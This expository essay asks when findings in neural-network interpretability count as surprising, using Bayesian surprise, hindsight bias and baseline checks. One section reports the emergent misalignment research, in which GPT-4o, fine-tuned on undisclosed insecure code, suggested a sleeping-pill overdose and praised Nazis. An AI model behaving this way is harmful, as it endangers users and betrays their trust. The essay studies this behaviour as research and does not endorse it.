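# When is a finding about the inside of a neural network surprising?

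## What "surprising" and "strange" mean for a finding about a network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network to produce its output. Interpretability researchers often call their results surprising, strange or alien. Others reply that the results were predictable, or that human thought is no tidier. Some of this disagreement is about networks, but much of it comes from what each person believed beforehand and what they are comparing the network with.

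A finding about simple addition drew both reactions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model runs two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The technology news site TechSpot called this "way weirder" than adding the ones and carrying the ten. In a forum thread headed *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, one reader said they did sums in exactly this way and felt a little targeted by the word "odd". Another thought the method was odd only for software, which they expected to produce 95 at once. None of the three disputed the finding. TechSpot compared the model's method with the one taught in school, the first reader with their own mental arithmetic, and the second with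 a calculator.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a very large mathematical function made of units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on one number. In a language model, the input is text converted into numbers, and the output is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training runs the network over huge quantities of text, compares each prediction with the word that followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats until the predictions are good.

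Engineers design a network's layers, training procedure and measure of error, but nobody writes the method by which the finished network adds two numbers or finds a rhyme. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that networks "aren't built; they're grown." They also point out how odd it is that a researcher can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any number inside the system, and still not know how the network does what it does. Biologists have met a similar problem with a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. A complete map of its neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

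The numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input are its activations. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stands for something. He and colleagues give the examples of an edge in a picture and the Golden Gate Bridge. A network doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have to posit them and then discover them, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to what physicists did with subatomic particles.

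A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out one step of a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas, which lead to the answer "Austin". Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Such interventions matter because a feature might be active during a computation without contributing to it. If changing the feature changes the answer in the predicted way, the feature probably does contribute.

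### Three comparisons in one word

A researcher who calls a finding surprising may be comparing it with a prior, a baseline network or human thought. Each comparison needs different evidence, and a finding that is surprising by one can be unremarkable by another.

A researcher's prior is how probable they thought a claim was before seeing the result. Saying that a result departed from someone's prior partly says something about that person, and outsiders can check it only if the person recorded the expectation in advance. Memory is a poor substitute for a record because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they had foreseen it, an error called hindsight bias.

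A baseline network is an untrained, randomised or differently trained network that researchers use to see whether a finding would have appeared anyway. This comparison doesn't depend on what anyone expected to find. Suppose an analysis of a language model finds features that seem to track the length of a sentence. If the same analysis finds much the same features in a network with random weights, then training on language did not create them.

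Comparing a network's procedure with human thought requires facts about how people think, and it is easy to pick whichever human method suits one's conclusion. People add in columns with carrying, but they also estimate a sum and then fix its last digit. Claude's procedure differs from the pencil-and-paper method that schools teach. It may or may not differ from what people do in their heads, and the forum reader's remark is at most weak evidence on that question.

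The calculator comparison is better understood as a source of priors than as another standard. A reader who thinks of a language model as software expects exact, instant arithmetic and is surprised by anything else. The surprise comes mainly from the reader's mistaken assumption about what kind of object the network is.

### Why a finding can be surprising without being strange

A result is surprising when it greatly changes what someone believed, so whether it is surprising depends on who is judging it. A mechanism is strange when it differs from how humans do the same task, whether or not anyone expected it. The two properties are independent, and recent findings include examples of all four combinations.

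The way Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes surprised the researchers who studied it, but it was not strange. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. Anthropic had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, and expected it to deal with the rhyme only at the end of the line. But choosing a rhyme first and then writing towards it is a familiar way to write verse. One participant in the 'brain scanner' forum thread said that people do exactly this, and another asked how the result could be surprising at all. The second comment came after the result was public, so it shows little about what that reader would have predicted.

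The way some models represent numbers is an example of the opposite combination, strange but expected. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the language model Llama 3.1 8B places each number on several circles at once. The number 17 sits at position 7 on a circle of ten, at position 2 on a circle of five and at position 1 on a circle of two. Goodfire concedes that this "probably seems like an alien solution", and nobody learns to count this way. But mathematicians know the technique as Fourier decomposition, and several earlier papers had found such circles. For instance, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had found numbers arranged as a helix in three mid-sized language models. A specialist who knew these papers had little reason to be surprised by Goodfire's finding.

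The same investigation produced a result that was apparently both surprising and strange. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 to February. It reuses a general mechanism for addition in base 10, even though, as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) note in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the technical paper behind Goodfire's account, its representations of the months form a circle, which would seem to suit arithmetic modulo 12. Goodfire reports being surprised that the model used a single mechanism for plain sums and for questions about days and months. It is less clear that the result is strange, because Goodfire only suspects that people don't answer the question this way and offers no data about people.

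The best candidate for a finding that was neither surprising nor strange may be how Claude handles "the opposite of small" in different languages. Anthropic found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active whether the question came in English, French or Chinese. Research on smaller models had already hinted at shared grammatical mechanisms, so a specialist might have guessed something close to this result. TechSpot, which had found the way Claude does addition weird, thought this was almost like what a human would do. But TechSpot supposed that its readers would expect a separate component for each language, and any who did would have been surprised.

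Explaining a finding can make it less surprising without making it less strange. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a good explanation closes the gap between current theory and a phenomenon, so that the phenomenon was to be expected. Goodfire, for example, explains the shared mechanism by the limited number of weights in a network, which leads training to favour using the same ones for related tasks. Someone who accepts this explanation should be less surprised by the next shared mechanism, but using one to work out a date would still be strange.

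### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The everyday notion of surprise is ambiguous even when the observer and the expectation are fixed. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and related fields and found no consensus among them. In their example, someone opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of sun. That person may be surprised because the prediction failed, or because they now have to trust the forecaster less. These two reactions correspond roughly to the two measures that matter most for scientific findings.

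Surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, measures how improbable the data were. If an observer gave the data D a probability P(D), then

surprisal = −log₂ P(D).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the data moved the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who spreads belief over a set of hypotheses M. The prior P(M) describes those beliefs before the data and the posterior P(M | D) describes them afterwards. The surprise is the divergence of the second from the first:

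S = Σ P(M | D) · log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ],

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. If the posterior equals the prior, S is zero. Itti and Baldi name the unit a "wow", which for a single hypothesis corresponds to a doubling of its probability. They insist that surprise is relative: the same data can carry different amounts of it for different observers, or for one observer at different times.

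Suppose two researchers consider the claim that a certain network chooses its rhymes in advance. The sceptic gives the claim a probability of 0.10 and the believer gives it 0.80. An experiment then produces a result that is 20 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and both researchers agree on that figure. The sceptic began with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20/29, or 0.69. The surprise is

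0.69 · log₂(0.69 / 0.10) + 0.31 · log₂(0.31 / 0.90) ≈ 1.44 bits.

The believer's odds rise from 4:1 to 80:1, a probability of 0.99, and the same formula gives 0.25 bits. So the sceptic is nearly six times as surprised by the same result, although neither has made a mistake. The table also shows two variations.

| Result of the experiment | Sceptic, prior 0.10 | Believer, prior 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
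| 20 times likelier if the claim is true | moves to 0.69; 1.44 bits | moves to 0.99; 0.25 bits |
| 3 times likelier if the claim is true | moves to 0.25; 0.13 bits | moves to 0.92; 0.08 bits |
| 20 times likelier if the claim is false | moves to 0.006; 0.12 bits | moves to 0.17; 1.34 bits |

The middle row is relevant to arguments about published findings. A person may be unsurprised by a result because they already believed the claim or because they find the evidence weak. One participant in the 'brain scanner' forum thread distrusted a private company's account of its own product, and asked whether the marketing department had reviewed the paper. Anthropic itself warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. A sceptic who puts the ratio at 3 instead of 20 for such reasons is hardly surprised and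 remains sceptical.

Surprisal, unlike Bayesian surprise, depends on the absolute probabilities of a result and not only on their ratio. If the result has a probability of 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.03 when it is false, its overall probability for the sceptic is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.087, a surprisal of about 3.5 bits. Describing the result in much finer detail, so that it becomes a hundred times less probable on either hypothesis, raises the surprisal to about 10.2 bits. The ratio is still 20, so the sceptic still ends with a probability of 0.69 for the claim, and the Bayesian surprise is still 1.44 bits. When the data are equally improbable whether the claim is true or false, the surprisal can be arbitrarily large without changing any belief about the claim. Itti and Baldi make this point against methods that treat every outlier as important.

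*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) retells the standard illustration, which is television static. A viewer who turns on a television and sees static is surprised at first, because it suggests a fault, but then expects more static. Each new frame is still an unpredictable arrangement of random dots, so its surprisal stays very high, but the viewer no longer learns anything from it.

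Interpretability papers contain many details that no one could have predicted, and a reader who measures surprise by unpredictability will be impressed by nearly all of them. For example, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition mechanism in Llama to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons of the relevant type in layer 18, which implies a pool of about 14,000. If every set of 28 had been equally likely, the surprisal of finding this particular set would be close to 290 bits. Which 28 they were doesn't affect anyone's view of language models, but the small number of neurons could, and so could the fact that the same ones served every task the team tried.

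Bayesian surprise is therefore the closer match to "a result that greatly changes what someone believed". Some evidence suggests that it also matters outside mathematics. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72 per cent of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average by their measure. It predicted gaze nearly 20 per cent better than the next best of six measures. But they measured surprise for patches of an image, so applying their result to opinions about a scientific claim is an analogy.

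The measure also has weaknesses. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a critique of both definitions, objects that Bayesian surprise shrinks as beliefs become more certain. In the worked example, a second independent result, as strong as the first, would take the sceptic from 0.69 to 0.98 but register only 0.41 bits. A finding may therefore score low only because someone else found similar evidence earlier. Perhaps a more serious problem for interpretability is that the formula needs the list of hypotheses in advance. For addition, Anthropic mentions two natural guesses, a memorised table of sums and the longhand method from school, and the model's procedure matched neither. An observer who had divided all belief between those two would have had no other hypothesis to move it to. Researchers keep some belief back for "something else", but they seldom say how much, and without that figure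 nobody can compute how surprised they ought to have been.

### Levels of description

Strangeness has no comparable formula. Whether a network differs from a person depends on how one describes them. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

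He and colleagues explain the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal, binary or even Roman numerals, and with decimals it would start from the last digit and carry whenever a column passes nine. At the implementation level, the parts might be gears or silicon. An old mechanical register that works in decimals and a phone that works in binary show the same total for the same groceries, so they agree at the computational level but differ at the other two. A clerk who adds the column with a pencil gets the same total by the same procedure as the mechanical register, and differs from it only at the implementation level.

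Researchers know much more about some levels of a neural network than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. What the network computes can often be tested from outside. Interpretability has to uncover the procedure, and strangeness, in the sense used for findings about networks, concerns this level. We can't infer anything about the procedure from the difference between silicon and brain tissue, or from the fact that Claude and a schoolchild both get 95.

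People disagree about 36 and 59 partly because a procedure can be described coarsely or finely. "Estimate the size, work out the last digit, combine the two" is a coarse description, and the forum reader recognised it. A finer description would have to include how the network represents 36, how it arrives at the estimate, and how it joins the two parts. A person and a network could match on the coarse description and have nothing in common on the finer one, so someone who calls the method human and someone who calls it alien may both be right about the level they are considering.

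## Expectations recorded before the result

Researchers rarely write down how likely they thought a result was, so most claims about surprise rely on memory, which hindsight bias distorts in a fairly predictable way.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the problem in 1975. In the experiments in his *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four had false information.

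Students who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory over the Gurkas at 33.8 per cent on average, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11.

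The students in this first experiment may not have made a mistake, because the news that the British won is some evidence of how strong they were. So Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the error was 8.7 points. Knowing the result distorted the students' estimates of what they and other people would have thought without it.

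FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failed ones. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the position of a reader who insists that a published finding was obvious.

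Misremembering a prior by 9 points can matter a good deal. If the sceptic in the earlier worked example remembered a prior of 0.10 as 0.19, they would calculate a Bayesian surprise of about 0.85 bits instead of 1.44.

Researchers are also tempted to exaggerate their surprise, because unexpected results are more interesting to publish and read about. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, complains that Anthropic and its employees accompany each of their interpretability papers with claims of groundbreaking progress and of a model "even more interpretable than they thought". One reader replied that eye-catching results are important for building excitement about the field. That may be true, but it is also a reason to give less weight to a research team's claim to be surprised by its own result.

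Hindsight bias and the wish for novelty distort memories of surprise in opposite directions. A researcher who remembers being surprised has at least resisted hindsight bias, unlike a reader who remembers not being surprised. But nobody knows how large either distortion is in a particular case, so one can't simply be offset against the other.

### Rhyme planning in Claude

A remembered expectation can still be informative, as in Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, published in March 2025 together with the result that contradicted the expectation. The researchers had guessed that the model would leave the rhyme until the end of the line. They therefore expected to see two parallel paths inside the network feeding into the last word, one making sure that it made sense and the other making sure that it rhymed. Reporting this is more informative than only saying that the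 result was surprising, because it identifies the hypothesis that failed.

The test case was a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern already active at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

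The "green" result is harder to explain without planning. Nothing in the poem called for that word, yet the model wrote a line that led sensibly to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) adds that the interventions redirected the rhyme only when the researchers made them at the line break.

There was some reason to expect no planning, since a line can rhyme without it. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of planning in a range of models, points out that earlier poetry programs had produced acceptable verse with relatively simple tools, so the quality of Claude's rhymes was not strong evidence either way. But it also cites three papers from 2024 that had found signs of implicit planning in particular language models. A specialist who had read them should have thought there was a fair chance of planning.

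The way language models are trained also gave a more general reason to expect the finding. A model produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time, but training doesn't limit it to computing only one word ahead. When the model predicts a later word, it can use activations from earlier positions, so training to reduce errors on the later word also adjusts what the network computes at those earlier positions. If preparing a rhyme at the line break improves the model's predictions at the end of the line, training can produce that preparation. The forum reader who saw nothing surprising in the finding made a looser version of this argument.

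The failed expectation therefore belonged partly to one research team and partly to anyone who inferred the computation from the form of the output. Human speech doesn't obviously support it either. Someone who says "put the fridge in the milk" must have had both nouns in mind before saying the first, so speakers plan at least a few words ahead. But they often start a sentence before choosing all its words, and casual conversation doesn't require them to choose the last word of a whole line in advance. Claude's method therefore looks unusual compared with conversation, though it is an ordinary way to write verse.

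### Planning in other models

Later studies suggest that Anthropic's original guess was closer to the truth for other models than for Claude. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. In all three families, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

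To check whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui added activation patching, which replaces some activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. By this test, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the information at the line break. The other models encoded some information about the coming rhyme but did not rely on it there.

This result may be compatible with *What's the plan?*, though the two seem to conflict. That paper reports that researchers could change the rhyme in many models by steering, that is, by adding a chosen pattern to the activations. Steering shows that a model can respond to a rhyme signal, but it can push activations further than they would normally go. Patching uses activations the model produced itself, so it comes closer to testing whether the model normally depends on them.

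*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning and reaches a similar conclusion. Under this definition, a model plans only if an internal representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first rather than "a". Some models passed this test, because the article changed when the researchers removed the features for the planned word. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. Steering elicited more planning, and this effect grew with model size.

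None of this contradicts the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model that Anthropic studied with different tools. But it does narrow the surprise, because experiments on one model don't show that language models in general plan their rhymes. A researcher who expected a language model to write most of a line without planning its end would have been wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku but roughly right about many of the other models.

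### Emergent misalignment and its survey

Researchers sometimes collect expectations before releasing a result. The best-known recent case concerns emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a small amount of training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make a language model behave badly in general. Later work traced this effect to features inside the network.

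The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes picked leading Nazis.

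The group had not been looking for this result. Evans told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that they had trained the model for a project on whether models can describe their own habits. The model gave itself a low score for alignment with human values, and Betley wondered whether the score was accurate. Evans at first suspected that the training had broken the model, so that it gave random answers, a few of them nasty.

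The controls made that less likely. Fine-tuning on nearly identical examples with secure code produced misbehaviour in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of answers. Most of the effect also disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time on questions fixed in advance, and about 20 per cent on a set chosen because it brought out the effect. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of samples.

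Before releasing the emergent misalignment paper, the team gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of real and other plausible findings. The researchers judged how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

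This design avoids hindsight bias because nobody can adjust a remembered expectation to fit a result they have not seen. Mixing in other findings also matters, because a colleague who is asked only "Would you expect insecure code to turn a model into an admirer of Hitler?" can guess that something odd has happened.

Evans's summary doesn't include the number of respondents, how the team chose them, or the ratings for the real and invented results. He calls it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Without the ratings for the invented results, it is hard to judge how far the real ones stood out, since researchers might find most items on such a list surprising. The emphasis on Hitler is a related problem, because few people would have named him even if they expected the model to become generally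 malicious.

The survey still supports the claim that this group of researchers did not expect the headline result. Later papers have used it to support broader claims. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, says experts found the result highly unexpected and treats this as a sign of an alarming gap in understanding. That may be right, but a survey of an unstated number of experts is weak evidence for a judgement about a whole field.

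### "Of course, we all expected that"

The survey soon proved useful, because many people online called the result obvious. One argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied that researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected the result. The critic conceded the point about the survey and said he disagreed with those researchers.

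*On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of the people who claimed to have expected the result were misdescribing what they had thought. Fischhoff's experiments make this plausible for the group, but they can't show whether any one person did so. Some commenters were more careful. One said he had not expected the result at all, though it didn't surprise him in retrospect. He would have predicted a general loss of ability and perhaps a habit of offering to hack things. Another said he had predicted the result and was still surprised, but his prediction had only been that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Almost any side effect would fit that prediction, so this result gives it little support.

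A third commenter was surprised at how much bad behavior came from bad code alone, but not that a model could take on a bad persona. He already thought of a chatbot's personality as one of many characters that a model learns from its training text. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know of any theory that had predicted the result. Someone with a theory of personas could have considered a broad change of character more likely without predicting that insecure code would trigger it.

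### How the result became easier to expect

Later work on the models' internals has made the persona explanation more convincing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified features for misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature with an especially strong influence. Increasing these features made a model more misaligned, and suppressing them made it less so. The toxic persona feature sometimes identified a harmful training procedure before tests of the model's answers showed any harm. This small forecast is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit to known results.

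Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. They worked with four openly available models and found that steering a single feature could make a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Villains are far more common in human writing than assistants that behave well except when writing Python code.

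Evans offers a similar explanation. Fine-tuning has to change the assistant's character so that insecure code becomes likely. Generally malicious assistants are more common in the training text than ones that are malicious only when writing code, so the broad change may be easier to learn. This is an argument about probabilities, and anyone who accepted it in 2024 would have had good reason to expect something like emergent misalignment.

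An explanation devised after the result could just be a redescription of the misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any misaligned model was trained, then tested whether those directions contributed to the later misalignment, with random directions as a control. This gives stronger grounds for thinking that the personas already existed and helped cause the misalignment.

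Some researchers now think the original surprise came from looking at the problem the wrong way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for studying emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from training data, and asks whether it counts as "emergent" at all given what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

The persona account may not cover everything. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on a set of aesthetic preferences, 5.88 per cent of coherent responses were misaligned, and after training on a set of scatological ones, 4.52 per cent were. The paper compares these figures with 4.01 per cent in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. The figures come from different experiments, and GPT-4o misbehaved much less when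 trained on secure code as a control, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of malicious data. But it suggests that unusual training data of any kind could cause some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment. Anyone who now finds the phenomenon obvious because "bad data makes bad models" would have to explain these figures too.

### How well experts predict research results

An expert's surprise is informative only if experts usually predict such results well, and the evidence from AI research gives reason to doubt that they do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models descriptions of two competing research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers.

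The human comparison used 45 pairs of ideas and 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of the five specialists was right on 48.9 per cent of the pairs, about the same as chance. Even counting only the best specialist on each topic, picked afterwards from the same test, raised the score to only 60 per cent.

The specialists did not agree with one another much either. On average, an individual matched the majority of the five 75.1 per cent of the time. Each person's own vote helps to make up the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 68.75 per cent of the time.

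Wen and colleagues' own system combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool that searched for related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4 per cent), against the experts' 22. With so few pairs, the difference is suggestive but far from conclusive. The system's score of 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is firmer, although no experts attempted that set. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent.

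The scores for people and models are not strictly comparable, because the researchers showed each pair to a model twice, once in each order, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. Random guessing would score 25 per cent under that rule, so the untuned model probably did somewhat better than chance. The rule also means that the fine-tuned system's lead over the experts is, if anything, larger than it looks.

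Two newer studies also find that experience of past results helps models predict new ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models fine-tuned for the task matched or beat leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. This knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer.

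All three studies concern which method scores higher, but a leaderboard can't settle a question about mechanism, such as whether a network plans its rhymes. Still, if specialists do no better than chance on questions with only two possible answers, they should probably not be very confident about questions where even the list of answers is incomplete. An expert with suitably modest expectations would often be mildly surprised by a result but seldom astonished. An expert's astonishment may therefore reflect overconfidence as much as anything about the network.

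### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, the AI safety researcher who complained about overselling, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The paper came out later that month, and Casper scored his predictions the same day. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market based on his list, records the wording and the probabilities.

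| What Casper thought the paper might contain | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Changing hand-picked features while the model runs | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Loss of unwanted abilities when the autoencoder is active | 20% | No |
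| Fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training on the features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not picked to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. He had assigned a probability p to each thing it might do, and he added 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it did not do. The total equals the number of things that happened minus the number he expected. Three things happened and his probabilities add up to 3.74, so the score was −0.74.

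But Casper's forecast was good. Everything he considered more likely than not happened, and nothing else on his list did. If the ten predictions were independent, he had given this exact pattern a probability of about 25 per cent, higher than any other, and about a one in three chance that none of the seven harder achievements would appear. The paper disappointed him but gave him little reason to be surprised. His disappointment was about the field's slow progress towards practical uses, which he had already expected and written down.

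The exercise has limits as a model for others. Casper judged his own predictions, and two of them needed interpretation. He counted Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features as demonstrating a useful type of task but not as fixing a harmful behaviour, because the researchers had not shown that their method could compete with alternatives. He also predicted which experiments a paper would contain, which depends on Anthropic's priorities as well as on what is possible. The market was a test of what is possible. It would resolve to "yes" if at least eight of the ten were achieved publicly within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, and it resolved to "no".

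### What a useful forecast records

A team that publishes forecasts of an interpretability result should report who made them and what those people already knew. A survey of researchers who had read the 2024 papers on planning would test something different from a survey of people who had only used a chatbot. If the team can't publish names, it can report how many people responded, how it found them and what experience they had. Wen and colleagues did this for their specialists, 68 per cent of whom had published on the topic assigned to them.

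The date of a forecast shows what evidence the forecaster could have used, as well as whether the forecast came before the result. Someone asked about emergent misalignment in January 2025 had no persona experiments to draw on, whereas someone asked in 2026 could have read several. Their answers could differ widely even if both reasoned equally well from the evidence they had.

Forecasters also need a list of alternatives, with a probability for each and some left over for "something else". For the rhyming couplets, the list might have run as follows:

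- The activations at the line break contain no information about the coming rhyme.
- They contain it, but the model doesn't use it.
- The model uses it to choose the last word only.
- The model also uses it to choose the words that lead up to the last one.
- Something else happens.

A probe alone can't distinguish the second possibility from the third or fourth, so the researchers would have to decide in advance which experiment would tell the possibilities apart. Given such a record, a forecaster who favoured the second possibility would be wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, and right about most of the models Ma and Rui tested.

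## Checks against untrained and differently trained networks

A result can depart from a forecast recorded in advance without depending on anything the network learned. To test whether it depends on training, researchers run the same analysis on a baseline network.

How far a finding should change anyone's mind depends, as with the sceptic and the believer, on the ratio between the result's probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. The second probability is hard to guess, but researchers can estimate it with a baseline network. Suppose a method reports a meaningful-looking feature in 90 per cent of trained networks and 85 per cent of untrained ones. The ratio is only 1.06, so a sceptic who gave a probability of 0.10 to the claim that training produced the feature should move to about 0.105. If the method reported such a feature in only 3 per cent of untrained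 networks, the ratio would be 30 and the sceptic should move to 0.77.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis tested many small regions separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. Even if there is nothing to find, 600 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about 30 positive results.

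*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reproduces the effect in BERT, a widely studied language model, by giving it random weights and feeding it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success, although the network itself had never been trained.

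The paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. Its greater concern is effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network. Random weights scramble a sentence but don't necessarily erase it, so a probe can pick up traces of words such as "awful" and learn during its own training that they go with bad reviews.

The paper's remedy is to analyse randomised copies of the network in the same way as the trained one. If training made no difference, the trained network would be like any other copy, and its chance of scoring highest among itself and 20 copies would be 1 in 21. That is just under 5 per cent, so 20 copies are enough for a conventional significance test. When the paper applied such a test to probing, some false discoveries disappeared and the apparent effects in standard analyses became substantially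 smaller.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can succeed because the network's activations contain the relevant information, or because the probe learned the task during its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to tell how much of a probe's success could come from its own training.

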